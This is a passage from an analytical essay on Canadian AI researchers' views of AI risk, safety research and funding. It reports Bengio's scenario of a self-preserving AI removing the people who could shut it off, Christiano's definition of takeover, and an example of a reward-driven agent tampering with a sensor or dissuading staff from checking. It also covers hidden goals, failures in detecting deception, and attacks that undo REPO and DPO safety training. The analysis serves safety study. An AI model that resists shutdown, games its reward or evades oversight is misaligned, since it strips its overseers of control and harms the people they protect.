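Bengio agrees that dependence matters but doubts it will last as long as the essay suggests. He argues that once an AI matches the best human researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it to speed up its own research, including research on robots. An AI that wanted to preserve itself and could use robots for physical work would then have a reason to remove the people who might switch it off. Neither Bengio nor the essay gives a date, but the essay's reassurance holds only while robotics advances slowly.

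Even while it lasts, AI's dependence on people protects them less than it first seems to. An AI that needs miners, engineers and chip makers does not need everyone. Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar write that people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people, but this comparison weakens their case, because people have cleared many forests while depending on plants for oxygen.

AI's dependence on people also does little to prevent a takeover in which they survive. In November 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano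 thinks many deaths are reasonably likely during or soon after a takeover, but his definition does not require them. If AI systems took control and kept people alive because they needed their work, that would still be a takeover. The forecast is his personal judgment, but the distinction between takeover and extinction holds even if he is wrong about the date.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in detail to the argument about checkpoints. They argue that it would be too late to rely on the checkpoints once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems without waiting for access, and keep copies of itself in many places. This explains how an AI might gain power better than how it would keep chip factories running without workers. The paper also defines a superintelligence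 as better than people at almost everything, which makes it easy to credit one with whatever abilities the argument requires.

Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about stopping before anyone builds such a system, but they see two obstacles. New abilities can appear in models without warning, so people may not recognise a dangerous system in time, and companies may not stop even when asked. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Uuk works for that institute, but the companies' refusal is documented, and it counts against the essay's assumption that a warning will lead people to act.

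### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Richards and colleagues argue that talk of extinction uses up limited attention. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and a law written with superintelligence in mind may work badly for other problems. For instance, limits on publishing AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading but also make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies.

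The best test so far comes from the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people and published their hypotheses in advance. Separate groups read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was, or how large its impact would be.

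Headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. Their effect on worries about present harms was small and inconsistent.

| Study | Participants | Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
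| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on 10-point scales, neither statistically significant after adjustment |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No statistically significant change after adjustment |

The fall in perceived impact in the second study is the only result that favours the essay. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. In that study, every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones, including the one that had just read about extinction.

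This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about regulators, researchers and funders, who have limited time and money and were the essay's main concern. An official may still care about discrimination but spend the year writing a law about superintelligence.

The evidence on what governments do is patchier but points in a similar direction. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They accept that there can be trade-offs, for example when cleaning biased training data does nothing about a more distant danger. In Canada, warnings of extinction largely faded from the headlines before returning in September 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from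 AI?* (2026). In the meantime, Canada and several other countries had turned towards AI's economic benefits, so less talk of extinction evidently doesn't guarantee more attention to present harms.

Bengio says that people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe for this reason. He replies that nobody would ask campaigners to drop climate change for the sake of fighting child labour. He adds that both camps want governments to regulate AI and face the same industry lobby. Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar also regretted the split between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, so they and Bengio agree more on this point than the titles of their pieces suggest.

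They may also have been right about what persuades the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting public campaign. Their work, which included testing messages on 1,063 people, found that concern rose when the subject was part of everyday life, such as employment, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who fear extinction might therefore persuade more people by talking about jobs first.

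### Sridhar's research on what happens inside models

In their 2023 essay, Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar listed ways to detect manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended among the research they thought worth funding. Sridhar's own research on cause and effect in AI is relevant to this. According to CIFAR's *Dhanya Sridhar*, one of her aims is to build systems that stay robust in situations that are new to them.

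In a February 2026 paper, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al.), Sridhar and five co-authors argue that claims in interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, often go beyond the evidence. They sort the evidence into three levels and use a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example.

At the lowest level, researchers find internal activity that predicts when the model will refuse. This doesn't show that the activity causes the refusal, because something earlier in the model may cause both. At the next level, they change the activity and see whether refusals change. That establishes an effect on the prompts they tried, but it doesn't show that they have found the whole mechanism or that the effect will hold against new ways around the safeguards. At the highest level, they ask whether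 a particular change inside the model would have prevented a specific harmful answer that a user has already obtained. Researchers mostly can't verify such claims without carefully controlled data.

This makes the checkpoints in the 2023 essay harder to rely on. A developer checking whether a model is becoming dangerous may look for signs of deception in its internal activity. If those signs are only correlated with deception, they could disappear in situations the developer did not test.

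Joshi, who works at Mila, also helped develop sparse shift autoencoders, a method published in 2025 that learns from pairs of examples that differ in one or more concepts, such as the sentiment or topic of a text. Under its assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, though not their order or scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data. Similarly, if every deceptive example in the data was also about money, a developer using the method to look for deception might find a mixture of the two.

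## Precup, Courville, Farnadi and Chandar on safety, and who signed the open letters

Precup's clearest public warning about AI concerns weapons. On 2 November 2017, weeks after she began leading DeepMind's Montreal laboratory, she, Bengio and three other researchers wrote to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Their letter, *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017), asked Canada to support a ban on weapons that select and kill targets without meaningful human control. They feared that such weapons would make wars larger, and faster than people could follow, and they wanted a treaty like the one Canada had led on landmines.

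In a comment published with the letter, Precup said that researchers had a moral obligation to keep AI a force for good and "prevent it from being mis-appropriated for harm". Her worry there is that people will misuse AI, and she does not appear to have said publicly whether she also fears extinction or a loss of control.

She was relaxed about AI's effect on jobs in an interview from the same autumn, RE•WORK's *Interview Doina Precup DeepMind landscape of Montreal AI*. Cars put carriage drivers out of work, she said, but there are now plenty of other drivers, and she expected AI to create more interesting and creative jobs than those it removed. Both statements date from five years before ChatGPT. Bengio, who co-wrote the weapons letter, has since changed his mind about the dangers of AI, so Precup's words from 2017 are a poor guide to her views in 2026.

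### Is reward enough?

In 2021 Precup and three other specialists in reinforcement learning, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Richard Sutton, published the paper "Reward is Enough", which CIFAR lists among her publications. They hypothesised that maximising reward could be enough to produce general intelligence.

The reasoning is that an agent in a complicated world needs many abilities to earn even a simple reward. Suppose a company rewards an agent only for keeping the tomatoes in a greenhouse healthy. To do this well, the agent would have to recognise plant diseases, plan for the winter and negotiate with suppliers. Engineers would not need to design each ability separately, because training would reinforce any ability that helps to earn the reward.

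Today's language models aren't a clean test of the hypothesis, because they learn a great deal by imitating human writing before any training with rewards. Reward might also be able to produce general intelligence in principle but require an impractical amount of trial and error.

The hypothesis matters to people who fear badly chosen rewards because its argument applies equally to bad and good rewards. If the greenhouse agent's reward depends on a sensor that measures leaf colour, the same skill at planning and negotiation would help it tamper with the sensor or talk the staff out of checking. Bengio reasons similarly about self-preservation, arguing that a single goal gives an agent grounds to acquire many other things. But the hypothesis is about how intelligence could arise, and it leaves open whether people will choose rewards well. Someone who accepts it could be either calm or alarmed,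 so we can't tell from it which Precup is.

### Erasing toxic text from inside a model

Precup's recent research includes a method for making language models less abusive. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in the usual safety training, which makes toxic answers less likely but leaves the model with the information it needs to produce them, so an attacker can bring them back. Precup is one of six co-authors, along with Hugo Larochelle, Mila's scientific director.

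Their method, REPO, uses prompts that each come with two continuations, one toxic and one harmless. The language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called a representation, which it uses to predict the next token. The researchers train a small second network to identify from these numbers whether a token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation. They then train the language model to make the second network fail. If the representations of toxic and harmless text become the same, the model's predictions also become the same, and it no longer follows toxic text with more toxic text.

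A model could fool the second network by turning everything into gibberish, so the researchers also penalise any change in its predictions on harmless text. The language model is trained to minimise

α × (change on harmless text) − (1 − α) × (error of the second network),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two aims. The minus sign means that the language model does better when the second network does worse.

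The researchers tried REPO on two sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and on Google's Gemma 2B, which has about two billion parameters. They compared it with several other methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common technique that trains a model to favour the better of two answers. An automated tool scored how likely a reader would be to find the models' output toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1.

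The team then attacked the trained models by retraining them on toxic examples, searching for strings of text that would push their internal activity back towards that of the original model, and calculating how training had shifted that activity so that they could cancel the shift. The table gives average toxicity on prompts from outside the training set.

| Stage | GPT-2 Medium, REPO | GPT-2 Medium, DPO | Gemma 2B, REPO | Gemma 2B, DPO |
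|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After safety training | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.244 |
| After retraining on toxic examples | 0.294 | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.304 |
| After adversarial text | 0.208 | 0.660 | 0.217 | 0.269 |
| After cancelling the internal shift | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.217 | 0.248 |

REPO was only slightly better than DPO before the attacks, and its main advantage appeared afterwards. Adversarial text made the DPO version of GPT-2 more toxic than the original model but had almost no effect on the REPO version. However, DPO did unusually badly under this attack, and the best of the other methods reached 0.347. REPO also left Gemma's general knowledge intact, with 42.2% of answers correct on a standard multiple-choice test, compared with 41.8% before.

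"Erasure" is still too strong a word for what happened to GPT-2. Its toxicity rose by more than 40% after retraining, and cancelling the internal shift weakened REPO about as much as it weakened DPO. Gemma held up better, which is encouraging, but even Gemma is far smaller than the models companies were selling in 2026.

Sridhar and her co-authors have argued that changing a model's internal activity shows an effect only on the prompts the researchers tried. Sepahvand and colleagues partly addressed that concern by testing new prompts and deliberate attacks. Their method, REPO, would be much harder to use against the dangers Bengio describes, because it needs thousands of paired examples. Toxic sentences and polite alternatives are fairly easy to collect, but nobody has a comparable collection for hidden goals, since a model with a hidden goal may write exactly the same sentences as a model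 without one.

### Fairness as a question about errors

The automated tool that scored these models can make mistakes, and it may make more about some people's writing than about others'. Farnadi works in algorithmic fairness, where researchers measure such differences.

Suppose a website uses a filter to remove toxic posts, and its users belong to two groups that write in different dialects. Each group writes 1,000 posts, of which 100 are toxic.

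| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts the filter removes | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless posts the filter removes | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 15% |
| Share of all posts removed | 12.5% | 21.5% |

The filter catches toxic posts from both groups at the same rate, so it passes one common test of fairness. It fails another because it is three times as likely to remove a harmless post from group B as one from the other group. Its overall accuracy of 89% doesn't show this difference.

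Engineers could try to give both groups the same error rates, but the filter could still be unfair in another way. Suppose they cut the false alarm rate for group B to 5%, and group B now writes 200 toxic posts instead of 100. The filter removes 160 toxic posts and 40 harmless ones from group B, so 20% of those removals are mistakes. For group A, 45 of 125 removals are mistakes, or 36%. The error rates are equal, but a removed post is much more likely to be harmless if it came from group A. When groups write toxic posts at different rates, an imperfect filter can't satisfy all these definitions of fairness at once, so someone has to choose which one matters most.

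This matters for safety tools. If developers used the first filter to label examples for a method like REPO, they could train a model to avoid harmless expressions from group B's dialect. The guardrail that Bengio proposes would also produce false alarms and misses, and it could perform acceptably on average while protecting one group of people badly. Fairness research is useful here whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction, so Farnadi's choice of field is not evidence of a view on that risk.

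### Courville and Chandar: when conditions change

Courville has worked on a problem close to one of Bengio's main worries, that a system can behave well in training and differently afterwards. In 2021 he, Krueger and six other researchers published a method called risk extrapolation, or REx, which CIFAR lists among Courville's publications. It is older than the other research described here, but it shows that two of the ten chair holders were working together on reliability well before Krueger got his chair.

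Ordinary training minimises a model's average error. REx uses data from several settings and also penalises differences in the model's error between them. In one version, training minimises the average error plus β times the variance of the errors across settings.

Suppose two models diagnose pneumonia from X-rays in two hospitals. The first relies partly on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on images of very sick patients, and its error rates are 2% and 14%. The second uses only the lungs and has a 9% error rate in both hospitals. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average error is lower, at 8%. REx adds β times the variance of the error rates to that average. With β set to 10, the first model scores 0.08 + 10 × 0.0036 = 0.116, while the second stays at 0.09 because its error rate doesn't vary. REx therefore selects the second model, which is more likely to work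 in a third hospital.

REx can only penalise a shortcut that works better in some training settings than in others. If both hospitals used the same scanner, the two error rates might be equally low, and REx would then not penalise the first model. A model that behaved well whenever anyone tested it would pose the same problem, because every test would give the same reassuring result.

Chandar's research covers language models and lifelong learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data after its initial training. This makes safety harder to check, because the model can change after it is tested. In the experiments on REPO and its rivals, retraining on a small number of toxic examples was enough to undo part of the safety training in every version of GPT-2 Medium that the researchers tested. A company that let its model keep learning from customers would need to repeat its safety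 tests regularly, or find a way to protect the model's safety training from later changes.

None of this research shows how worried Courville or Chandar is about AI.

### Who signed the open letters

Bengio signed the three best-known open letters on advanced AI. The first, from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) records that he co-signed it on 29 March, while he was still Mila's scientific director. Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction. In October 2025 he signed another Future of Life Institute statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

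Courville appears not to have been among the first signatories of the May 2023 statement. He wrote the textbook *Deep Learning* with Bengio and Ian Goodfellow, but The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* counted two of the textbook's authors among the signatories and named only Bengio and Goodfellow. He could have signed later. Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar wrote their Noema essay as a reply to the same statement, so they probably did not sign it. This evidence does not show whether the other holders signed any of the three.

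A missing signature proves nothing about a person's view. Some people never sign open letters, and others may take the risk of extinction seriously but think a six-month pause would achieve nothing.

Where people work is not a reliable guide to whether they signed, either. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, signed the May 2023 statement, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Business Insider, Hassabis recruited Precup himself. A signature is also weaker evidence of someone's views than it seems, because the May statement gives no probability and proposes no particular law, so people who agree on little else could sign it.

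### Public money for safety research

The federal government has given CIFAR $27 million to run a research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), according to CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026). The programme's co-directors are Catherine Régis, who holds a chair at Mila, and Nicolas Papernot.

At first, the programme leaned towards the priorities that Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar had recommended. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that it would focus on known and emerging risks and leave the longer-term risk to humanity's survival for later. CIFAR describes the programme's remit more broadly, as both the short- and long-term risks of the most advanced systems, and the grants fit that description better.

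The first ten Catalyst Grants, announced in June 2025, were worth $100,000 each for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers per project. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) reports that two went to chair holders covered here, Bengio and Gidel. Bengio is training AI to find the hidden reasons behind what people say and to estimate whether those explanations are accurate. He eventually aims to build a guardrail that monitors agents, a goal closely related to his work on Scientist AI. Gidel is looking for a more efficient, automatic way to discover weaknesses in language models, using techniques that researchers first developed to fool image-recognition systems.

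Mila researchers took part in five of the ten projects, most of which would be worth doing even if superintelligence never arrived. One of the five, led by Jackie Cheung and Jin Guo of McGill, studies how software engineers can keep control of code that AI helps them write. The programme also funded a tool to detect foreign interference and a safety system for automated chemistry laboratories, with a black box like an aircraft's.

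In February 2026 CIFAR committed $1 million to the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. CIFAR names Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other supporters, so the fund combines public money with money from companies that sell AI. Four Canadian projects got $165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year, according to Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Two of them are much closer to Bengio's concerns than the programme's early priorities would suggest. In Edmonton, Linglong Kong is studying whether corrective training can be trusted to fix a model that deceives its developers, and Bei Jiang is working on estimating the probability of failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests. None of the four projects went to Mila or to any of the ten holders.

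Another round in March 2026 gave over $1 million to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, lists work on political persuasion by chatbots, Indigenous control of data and the danger of patients trusting an AI because it sounds caring. Again, none of the ten holders was involved. Bengio and Gidel were the only holders to receive money across these three rounds, and they got $100,000 each.

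A grant of this size is small for Bengio, because the Canadian and German money promised to LawZero could reach about eleven times the budget of the entire CAISI programme. It matters more to a professor without a laboratory like LawZero, since it is close to what a typical chair awarded in 2026 pays in a year.
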